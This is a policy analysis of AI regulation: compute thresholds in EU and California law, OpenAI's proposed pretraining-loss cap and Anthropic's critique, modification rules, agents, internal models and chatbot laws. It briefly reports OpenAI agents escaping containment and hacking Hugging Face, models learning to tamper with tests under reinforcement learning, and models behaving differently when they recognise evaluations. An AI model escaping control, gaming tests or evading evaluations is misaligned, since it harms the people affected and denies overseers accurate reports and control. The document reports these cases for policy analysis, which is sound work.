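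Mistakes in a filter are tolerable if officials have a way to correct them. A developer that contests the EU's presumption is judged against the most advanced models, a standard that rises as the technology improves. It cannot rebut the presumption by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as ways of managing the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. For models below the threshold, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing test results with reported compute and investigating any model that performs unusually well. This would catch false reports, but it could also draw attention to a developer that reported accurately and had found a substitute for compute.

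The state laws have no such second step. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below California's threshold, even though US government tests had found them much easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The text of SB 53 in AGORA includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose serious risks and require further legislation.

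Reformers disagree about whether to raise or lower the thresholds. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's to 10^26, because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and it would overload the regulator. They acknowledge that more efficient training is a reason to lower it, since models need less and less compute to reach the same capability. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on local companies. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the following months.

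### The Claude models below the American line

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic's models are among the most capable in the world, so the American threshold of 10^26 did not cover many of the models it was meant to identify. Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

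Under the state laws, a developer does not have to publish a release report for a model below the threshold of 10^26 operations, or cover that model in its safety framework. Anthropic may publish similar documents anyway, but a company could legally choose not to. An older, weaker model that used slightly more than 10^26 operations would be fully covered.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would close much of this gap while adding little burden for small companies, because the revenue test would still limit the strictest state duties to large developers. A California State Assembly analysis describes the requirement for smaller developers that cross the compute threshold as a "high-level transparency report". The new threshold would also become outdated, since DeepSeek's V3 was already well below it in 2024.

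McCandlish's statement does not show that the law caused Anthropic to use less compute. Efficient training saves money with or without a threshold, and it leaves more chips for serving customers. California's fines are tiny compared with the value of a better model. A model kept just under 10^26 would also still be subject to the EU's rules, which apply above 10^25. A company that had designed its models to escape the law would have little reason to announce the gap and propose closing it, although a lower threshold would also bind its competitors. Better evidence would be a training plan that Anthropic cut back after California passed its law, or a group of models just under the threshold with no technical reason to stop there.

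The compute threshold also does not explain every gap in California's law. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The duty to report depends on what happened as well as which model was involved, so a lower compute threshold might not have changed the outcome.

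California may eventually rely less on its 10^26-operation training-compute threshold. In November, the Governor of California (2026) announced recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* that include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment. If the legislature applied those standards to every developer, developers would gain much less legal advantage by staying under the threshold.

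### Would avoidance be visible?

Erben and colleagues expect thresholds to create "selective pressure" towards compute-efficient designs, but this is still a prediction. They imagine a company using a training technique outside the official definition so that it can release a model without meeting the systemic-risk duties. DeepSeek's V3 and the Claude models of 2026 fit the prediction, but cost alone explains them equally well.

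The clustering test used to study Japanese car regulation could in principle show whether developers limit training compute to stay below the thresholds. Researchers could look for models bunched just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's public database, which includes estimates of training compute.

The test would probably miss all but a very large response. Only tens of AI models come near either threshold, far fewer than the car versions in the Japanese data, and companies often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders must estimate it. Errors of 40% in those estimates would scatter a cluster that sat 1% or even 10% below the threshold. A smooth pattern would therefore be weak evidence that developers had not responded. A developer that switched to distillation or longer reasoning might also end up far below the threshold, where nobody would look for a cluster.

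A change in the EU threshold would be a better test. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, developers who had been staying below 10^25 would have a reason to train larger models soon afterwards, and researchers could compare them with developers who had never been close to the threshold. Mid-sized companies planning runs slightly above 10^25 are the most likely to respond, because the EU's duties apply whatever a company's revenue. France and Germany have tried to help such companies by moving the threshold, which may cost the companies less than redesigning their models.

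## Proposed limits on pretraining loss

The American compute threshold missed most of the Claude models released in 2026 because training them took fewer operations than its drafters expected. A limit on pretraining loss would avoid this problem, since loss measures how well a model has learned to predict text, regardless of how much computation that took. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit in November 2026 as a voluntary industry standard.

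### What the number measures

At each step of pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40% to four successive tokens of unseen text. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, without their minus signs, are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92. Their average, 0.80, is the loss.

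Perplexity expresses the same loss on another scale. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of 0.80 gives a perplexity of about 2.2, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI calls its loss figures "log-perplexity". *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives them as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%, so small changes in loss can evidently accompany large changes in ability.

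Earlier research gives some support for using loss as a warning sign. Du et al. (2024) found that models of different sizes performed equally well on various tasks when they had the same pretraining loss. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a certain level. But all the models they compared had the same training data, architecture and method of dividing text into tokens, and competing companies differ in all three.

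### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, developers could treat a falling loss as a warning of new capabilities before anyone knows what to test for. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be.

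A long passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, sets out what developers would do:

1. They agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements".
2. They also agree on a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought.
3. No developer crosses the limit until the milestone has been reached.
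4. The industry then sets another limit and another milestone.

Pachocki left the first limit for the industry to choose and did not say who would enforce it.

Loss has practical advantages as a trigger. Developers can forecast it before a large run and measure it during training, so they can stop at the limit.

A cap would also put more pressure on design than the compute thresholds do. A developer can cross a compute threshold if it meets the requirements that then apply. No developer could cross a cap before the milestone, so every leading developer would have a reason to look for another way to improve its models.

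### How quickly OpenAI's loss is falling

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one, which would leave little time to agree on a limit.

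The faster rate may not last. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at about the same time. On this reading, much of the drop in loss was catching up. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that measuring on code distorts the trend, because developers have trained recent models more heavily on it.

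Broader capability scores do not show the same break in trend. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

A bigger problem for the proposal may be that models improved in the years before 2026 with little change in pretraining loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that time, mostly through post-training and longer reasoning.

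### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His main evidence comes from OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports those models' losses alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The last column adds an invented limit of 0.89.

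| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | Stopped |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4o and the two reasoning models, and it barely affects the pretraining loss. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

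Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model is likely to be able to do, not the most. A regulator setting a safety limit needs to know the most, because it has to know that the models it permits are not too dangerous.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted an equation that predicts each model's capability score from its pretraining loss and release date. With the loss held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52% of the 13.3-point yearly rise for the best open-weight models overall. The margin of error for that percentage is 35% to 75%.

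If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more money and staff into post-training, so progress might slow by less than half.

### Would a cap push developers towards a riskier method?

Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining alone would lead companies to build smaller pretrained models and rely more on reinforcement learning. This could make models less safe, because the behaviour that scores well may not be what the developer intended. For example, if a program scores coding work only by whether the tests pass, a model may learn to tamper with the tests.

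His evidence comes from Anthropic's own training, which uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (sets of tasks with a way to score the results). Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report.

This makes the warning plausible, but it does not show that a model that gets more of its ability from reinforcement learning is more dangerous than an equally capable model with stronger pretraining. Showing that would require comparing the two. Researchers are only beginning to measure such effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a way to calculate which training pressures make a trait more common. It notes that qualitative arguments currently dominate the subject.

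The shift could also help oversight, because a smaller pretrained model that reaches its answers through long written reasoning may give overseers more to read than a larger one that answers at once. It is unknown whether this benefit would outweigh the risk from flawed environments.

### A measure that presupposes a design

Loss works best for comparing similar models from one company. Each developer chooses a tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, and this choice changes the loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,170. If the first model's tokeniser divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, that model's loss per token is 0.90. If the second model's tokeniser produces 1,800 tokens, that model's loss per token is 0.65, which would put it beyond the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities.

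Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a shared limit than they are. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would largely solve this, and Ivanov made a similar correction. The companies would also need to test their models on the same text, since each now uses its own.

A different training objective would be harder to correct for. In masked prediction, the developer hides words throughout a passage and trains the model to fill them in using the text on both sides. This is usually easier than predicting the next word from the preceding text alone, so the two losses are not directly comparable. An agreement that defined its limit by next-token loss would need a separate rule for models trained this way. Without one, a developer might choose masked prediction to avoid the limit, even if it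 worked less well.

Developers could also make the loss look worse on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z because it gives that letter a probability of zero.

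A subtler version could also work. If one token in 200 contains a Z and the model gives each of these tokens a probability of one in a million, the average loss rises by about 0.07. That is almost half the difference in loss between GPT-4 and the model with the mathematics results. Kaplan thinks developers could evade the limit by changing training at almost no cost.

Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain a suspicious model to reveal abilities its developer had hidden. They expect auditors to catch blatant cases. But an unusual tokeniser or a new training objective may have a real technical purpose, so auditors would have to decide whether it counts as evasion.

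### Why the AI Futures Project still favours a limit

Larsen and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down. They analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing progress.

Their main concern is that researchers could keep discovering better pretraining methods while the cap was in force, even if their company could not use them in a large run. Someone might leak or steal the methods. If the company later broke the agreement, or the industry relaxed it, the company could apply them all at once and return to something close to its original path. Pachocki himself thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027, so the stock of unused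 methods could grow quickly.

Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every kind of slowdown has this problem. A company that moves chips away from capability research, for instance, can move them back. The delay does harm overall only if the later rush outweighs the time gained, and the industry could reduce the rush by lifting the cap gradually.

They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI system that is better at AI research than any human. Such a system could probably build more capable ones despite the cap. They regard this as a reason to add other limits, whereas Kaplan fears that a cap on pretraining could make development riskier. The disagreement depends largely on how much extra reinforcement learning a cap would cause. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to do a lot of it, but a cap would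 also free chips and staff for more.

### What each side would add

Pachocki's proposal includes unspecified "other measurements", so the two companies may be closer than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would keep publishing loss data but add three measures that do not depend on how a developer trained its model. Larsen and colleagues would limit research into better pretraining methods. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) instead proposes limiting the computation a company spends on making its models more capable, whatever method it uses.

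| Remedy | Proposed by | Gap it would close | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability score for the finished model | Kaplan | Gains from reinforcement learning | The result comes after training |
| Tests of whether a model can evade monitors | Kaplan | Dangers that a general score misses | A model may behave differently if it recognises the test |
| A measure of how much AI speeds up AI research | Kaplan | Rapid self-improvement | It relies on records inside the company |
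| Limits on progress in pretraining methods | Larsen and colleagues | Unused discoveries | A good idea may need little computation |
| Limits on computation for capability work | Westover and Sheffield | A shift from pretraining to other methods | Someone must separate capability work from safety work |

Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capability work, since they consider missing such work worse than restricting something harmless. Developers would then gain less from renaming a project or switching to a new kind of training, but the rule could also restrict some useful safety research.

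Kaplan links his measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under that proposal, a company that trains a model that advances the frontier would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. The rule would apply however the model was trained. It would address the danger, which both companies emphasise, of AI systems improving their successors faster than people can oversee them.

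Most of these remedies depend on information that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several independent organisations access to the company's internal systems and data. Larsen and colleagues likewise want a third party to judge whether companies comply with a loss limit. Without that third party, the limit would depend on each company honestly reporting a number it could easily change.

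## Rules that attach to a single released model

Compute thresholds and loss limits determine which models a rule covers. The duties mostly begin when a developer releases a model, and they assume that one company makes an identifiable model, finishes it at a known time and releases it, and that other companies then adapt it. This assumption fits less well when a model keeps changing, works as one part of a larger system, or never leaves the company that made it.

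Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with €20 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is €600 million, compared with a maximum fine of $1 million in California.

### Where the assumption appears

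The Commission's July 2025 guidelines acknowledge that techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. They therefore treat everything a company does after the large pretraining run as work on the same model, including work done after release. The company must keep its documentation current throughout the model's life and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing that risk.

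Release matters more in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. A developer that signs it must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model with systemic risk on the market, and must give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must update the report if that explanation no longer holds, for example because of further post-training, new tools or more inference compute. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version.

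The code also requires a new report every six months for a developer's most capable models. A developer can skip it if nothing relevant has changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model meets the code's test for being about as safe as a reference model.

California requires a release report for both a new frontier model and a "substantially modified version" of one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law does not define "substantially modified". Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, notes that developers would comply if they already publish the required information in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and limits.

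### Which outputs make a model general-purpose

The EU duties apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission's indicator for such a model is 10^23 FLOP of training compute plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the number after deciding that some of its original example models, which academics and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. The final figure is roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data.

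The European Commission chose these outputs because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission considers that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It included images and video because a model that generates them from text can also serve many purposes, though fewer.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech meets the indicator, but the Commission would not call it general-purpose, because it does one job. The July 2025 text was still the only version on the official web page in May 2026.

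### The one-third rule

When a company modifies another company's general-purpose model, the Commission treats the modifying company as the provider of the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. It chose a fraction because training on the same extra data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed threshold would have been stricter for companies that modify large models.

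A modifier that becomes a provider needs to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the full duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so that a third is 10^25.

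| Modification | Compute used | Threshold | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, one large modification | 1.2 × 10^25 | 10^25 | Yes |
| One company, one smaller modification | 6 × 10^24 | 10^25 | No |
| The same, but the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute | 6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Three companies in turn, each building on the last | 6 × 10^24 each, 1.8 × 10^25 in total | At least 10^25 for each company | No, if each is judged separately |

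In the third row, the Commission uses a third of its systemic-risk threshold in place of the unknown figure. Not knowing the figure makes the rule stricter here, whereas under American children's privacy law a company could reduce its duties by not learning a user's age.

The fourth row shows a gap in the guidelines, which have no rule for adding up successive modifications, whether by several companies or by one company in stages. The guidelines also don't specify whether the "original" for the second company is the first developer's model or the version it received. If it is the version received, the threshold rises at each step, from 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^25 and then 1.4 × 10^25. Either way, the final model has had 60% more training than the one the first developer assessed, and none of the three modifiers has had to assess it.

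Something similar can occur just below the systemic-risk line. If a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to another developer's model that took 8 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25, but the addition is only 31% of the original, so neither company crosses its own threshold. This can happen whenever the original took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. But the one-third figure is only an indicator, and the Commission could depart from it.

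Few companies are likely to arrange their work around these gaps soon. A modification using 10^25 FLOP would cost millions of dollars, and the Commission expects few modifications for now to reach a third of the original model's training compute. The more practical weakness is that a modification using little compute can greatly change what a model can do, as when a little extra training greatly improved a small model's mathematics.

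Regulators could instead measure behaviour directly. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing the original and modified models' abilities across many areas, or their answers to individual questions. This could detect fine-tuning that made a model expert in biological weapons, even if the fine-tuning used little compute. It would also take more time and money than measuring compute, and regulators would still need a threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues find no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one, and leave that choice to policymakers.

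### Models that keep learning after release

A model that adjusted its weights continuously as it worked would never have a finished version to assess. Under the guidelines it would remain a single model, so its developer would not have to treat each day's version as new but would have to assess its risks continuously.

The code of practice is harder to apply to a model that keeps learning. Turning on the learning is a deliberate change, but the adjustments that follow are automatic. Each one may be too small to affect the risk assessment, even if a month of them together would. California's phrase "substantially modified" raises the same problem.

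It is also unclear whether compute used after release counts toward the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If all of it counted, a model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and then used 1% of that amount each week to learn from its users would reach the threshold after 25 weeks. Under the guidelines, providers should monitor their compute throughout a model's life. But the recital that explains the threshold refers to work that improves a model "prior to deployment", so the compute used during those 25 weeks might not count.

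The AI Act has a partial solution for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the think tank CERRE, such a system can keep learning without a new assessment if its provider described and assessed the changes in advance. CERRE points out that this gives providers a reason to define the first assessment broadly. General-purpose models have no equivalent provision. To use such a provision, a developer would need to show before release how far further training could change the model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon.

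Current rules therefore favour models that keep their weights fixed and store what they learn as notes to read later. Adding notes uses no training compute and does not change the assessed weights, though the code still requires a new assessment if the model's capabilities change materially. This design may be easier to oversee, because people can read and delete a note but cannot easily find a particular lesson among billions of weights.

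### Systems that combine several models

A company can build a product from several models trained by other developers. The one-third rule never applies to the company because it does no training itself, and each model may be below the compute thresholds. California's release report covers each frontier model separately, not the combined product.

The EU code partly compensates for this. It covers only models, but it requires a developer's risk assessment to consider the software a model may become part of, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee it. A developer that combines its own models knows what the product will look like, but one that sells access to thousands of customers may not know which other models those customers use.

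CERRE gives a hypothetical example of how a combination of AI systems can fail. A hospital uses four systems from different vendors. The first estimates how risky an operation is, the second uses that score to advise on anaesthesia, the third uses it to set the alarm level for patients on the ward, and the fourth helps to allocate beds. The first vendor then updates its system to predict better for elderly patients. The new scores mean something slightly different, so the ward alarm may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. The update improved the first system and stayed within a plan its vendor had declared, so it probably would not require a new assessment.

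These are high-risk medical systems, which face stricter rules than most products built on general-purpose models. If a combination can escape the medical rules, a group of language models passing work to one another could more easily escape the looser rules that usually apply to them. The law makes it cheaper to assemble a capable system from separately assessed parts than to train one large model, and it is unclear whether anyone has to test the whole system.

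### Agents that depend on tools

An agent's abilities come partly from its model and partly from the browser, code editor, memory and instructions around it. A company that adds all of these to someone else's model has used no training compute, so the modification counts as zero under the one-third rule.

The code of practice is better suited to agents than the guidelines are. It lists access to additional tools and increased inference compute as possible reasons for a new assessment. The model's developer is responsible for that assessment, but CERRE notes that a developer selling access over the internet may know little about what its customers build. In California, adding a tool arguably doesn't modify the frontier model, so the developer might not have to produce a new report.

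The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on a system's intended purpose. If a company builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose system, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. But an office agent with access to a company's files might start comparing job candidates as part of a broader task, even though no one chose that purpose. CERRE considers the current rule a poor fit for this case and finds it unclear whether the agent's provider or the company using it would be responsible.

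These rules favour adding abilities through software over adding them through training. Developers would do much of this anyway, since connecting a tool is cheaper than a training run. The software route has a safety advantage, because a company can remove a tool or restrict its permissions in minutes, but tests of the bare model may reveal little about what the agent can do.

Duties that follow an incident depend less on how the developer built the agent. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many safety incidents they had experienced and how they had changed their risk assessments in response. The Act's advisory forum was also considering agents as a topic for future work.

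### World models and robot control

A world model predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an action, and a robot-control model chooses a robot's movements. The Commission gives models of weather and other physical systems as examples of narrow models that fall outside the definition even when trained with 10^24 FLOP. It does not discuss models that could operate many kinds of robot or simulate almost any everyday scene.

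Small differences in input or output could decide whether such a model meets the indicator. A world model that makes video from a written description meets it, but one that makes equally good video from camera images and steering commands does not, on a literal reading. A large robot-control model that outputs only movements would meet the indicator if its developers added speech.

The Act's broader definition could still cover a robot that only moves, but nobody has said how many physical tasks would make a "wide range". Cooking, cleaning and folding laundry might count as three tasks or as a single task, housework. The state laws don't list outputs, but they require "generality of output", which is just as vague when the outputs are movements.

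The indicator gives companies a slight incentive to leave out a robot's ability to speak or write. For most companies, avoiding the paperwork would hardly justify a worse product. The incentive is stronger above 10^25 FLOP, because a model that is not general-purpose cannot have systemic risk under the Act. Removing speech could also make the robot harder to supervise, since it could no longer explain what it was about to do.

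Such a robot would still face other rules. AI that performs a safety function in a machine can count as high-risk under the AI Act. CERRE notes that the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, specifically lists safety components that use machine learning.

### Fewer updates, or better-tested versions?

CERRE warns that if regulators treat too many changes as substantial, companies may stop improving their systems for fear of new compliance work. It was writing about high-risk systems, but the argument also applies to general-purpose models. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series.

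A simple calculation shows how strong the effect might be. Suppose each day of development makes a model worth another g dollars a day to its users once released, and each release requires an assessment that costs K. Waiting T days between releases leaves users without improvements worth gT/2 a day on average, while the assessments cost K/T a day. The total is lowest when

T = √(2K/g)

If g is $2,000 and K is $1 million, the developer should release a new version about every 32 days. If the assessment costs four times as much, the interval only doubles, to 63 days. These figures leave out the time the assessment takes, and that delay may cost a leading developer more than the assessment itself.

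The code of practice limits the burden by letting developers reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still valid. A change that only makes a model safer should not weaken the case for releasing the model, so the developer could normally release the change immediately. Developers also often test an updated model by sending it some users' questions and comparing the results, or by giving selected customers an early version. CERRE finds it unclear whether these trials count as research or as a release, and the Act provides an approved route for such trials of high-risk systems but not of general-purpose models.

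The more hopeful prediction is that release duties will encourage stable versions. Evaluators can repeat a test on fixed weights, and investigators can try to reproduce a failure. Customers that can stay on an old version also have time to check a new one before switching. This would help in another of CERRE's examples, where a vendor changes a hiring tool's accuracy by replacing its model with a newer one.

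Both predictions are that developers will make fewer, larger releases, but nobody has yet measured well whether the rules have caused this. For models that developers already sell in numbered versions, the benefit to testing probably outweighs a delay of a few weeks. The balance is worse for a model designed to learn continuously, because freezing it removes the feature that makes it useful. Larger releases also mean larger jumps in ability, and a stable version number is a poor guide to how the system will behave if the tools around the model change every week.

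### Models that stay inside the company

Duties that take effect at release don't cover a model before then, when its developer may already be using it to write code, run experiments or train other models. An unreleased model can still cause harm if someone steals its weights or it escapes its developer's control.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a powerful model that a company uses only for its own AI research. A recital in the Act exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes, but CERRE lists three conditions for this exemption: the processes must not be essential to a product or service for others, they must not affect people's rights, and the model must not have systemic risk. The third condition suggests that the most capable models are always covered. Yet the guidelines tie the duties to placing a model on the market, and their examples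 of internal use mention only the first two conditions. The Act also exempts research and development that takes place before a model reaches the market.

The code goes somewhat further by telling developers to take into account the models they are developing or using, as well as those they sell. The duty to notify the Commission about a model above the compute threshold can also arise before training starts.

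California addresses internal use more directly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the developer regularly sends summaries of these risks to the state's emergency services office through a confidential channel.

These rules place a relatively light burden on a developer that keeps its strongest model private and releases a smaller one distilled from it, since the larger model's training does not count towards the smaller one's total. Keeping the larger model private prevents the public from misusing it but also keeps outside researchers from finding its faults. The state may also learn about the larger model late, because on California's default schedule a developer could use a new model internally for almost three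 months before the next summary was due. The law also allows the developer to propose a different reasonable schedule.

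## Rules written for chatbots

Another group of laws regulates conversations with chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people use. They typically require a product to disclose that it is AI, remind people to take breaks, or direct anyone who mentions suicide to a crisis service. Many of these laws followed reports of teenagers becoming attached to companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The drafters mostly pictured someone typing to a machine that answers, but some newer products do not work that way.

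### Which products the laws cover

The EU has the broadest rule. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies must design any AI system "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that people know it is AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to voice assistants, robots and agents as well as chatbots. Article 50 makes an exception where it is obvious that the system is AI, but the Commission reads this narrowly.

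The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, covers systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses", are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". A general assistant such as ChatGPT could meet this definition even if its developer does not sell it as a companion.

New York's first companion law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), is narrower. It covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier conversations, asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that California's definition does not depend on stored history or unprompted messages.

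Governor Hochul signed a much wider New York law on October 28, 2026, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) applies to generative AI that has a natural language interface, "including via writing or sound", and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", which describes almost every AI assistant.

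China regulates services that provide continuing emotional interaction and "simulate human personality traits, thinking patterns and communication styles", in the wording that Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. Work assistants and educational tools are exempt only if they do not provide such interaction.

| Law | Customer service | Games | Voice assistants | Timed reminder | Status |
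|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Covered | Exempt if single-player and obviously AI | Covered, except for obvious cases such as AI that only helps to run a home appliance | In riskier settings, with no fixed interval | Applies since August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Exempt if the bot does nothing else | Exempt if the bot keeps to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex | Exempt if a stand-alone speaker forms no relationship and is unlikely to stir emotions | Every three hours, for known minors | In force since January 1, 2026 |
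| New York companion law | Exempt | No exemption | No exemption | Every three hours, for all users | In force since November 2025 |
| New York law on minors | Exempt if the bot cannot discuss anything else | No exemption | No exemption | None | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| China's interim measures | Exempt without continuing emotional interaction | No specific exemption | No specific exemption | Every two hours of continuous use | In force since July 15, 2026 |

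Congress had not passed a comparable law by late October, when Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. The House approved a children's online safety package in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced four competing proposals, some dealing with chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless".

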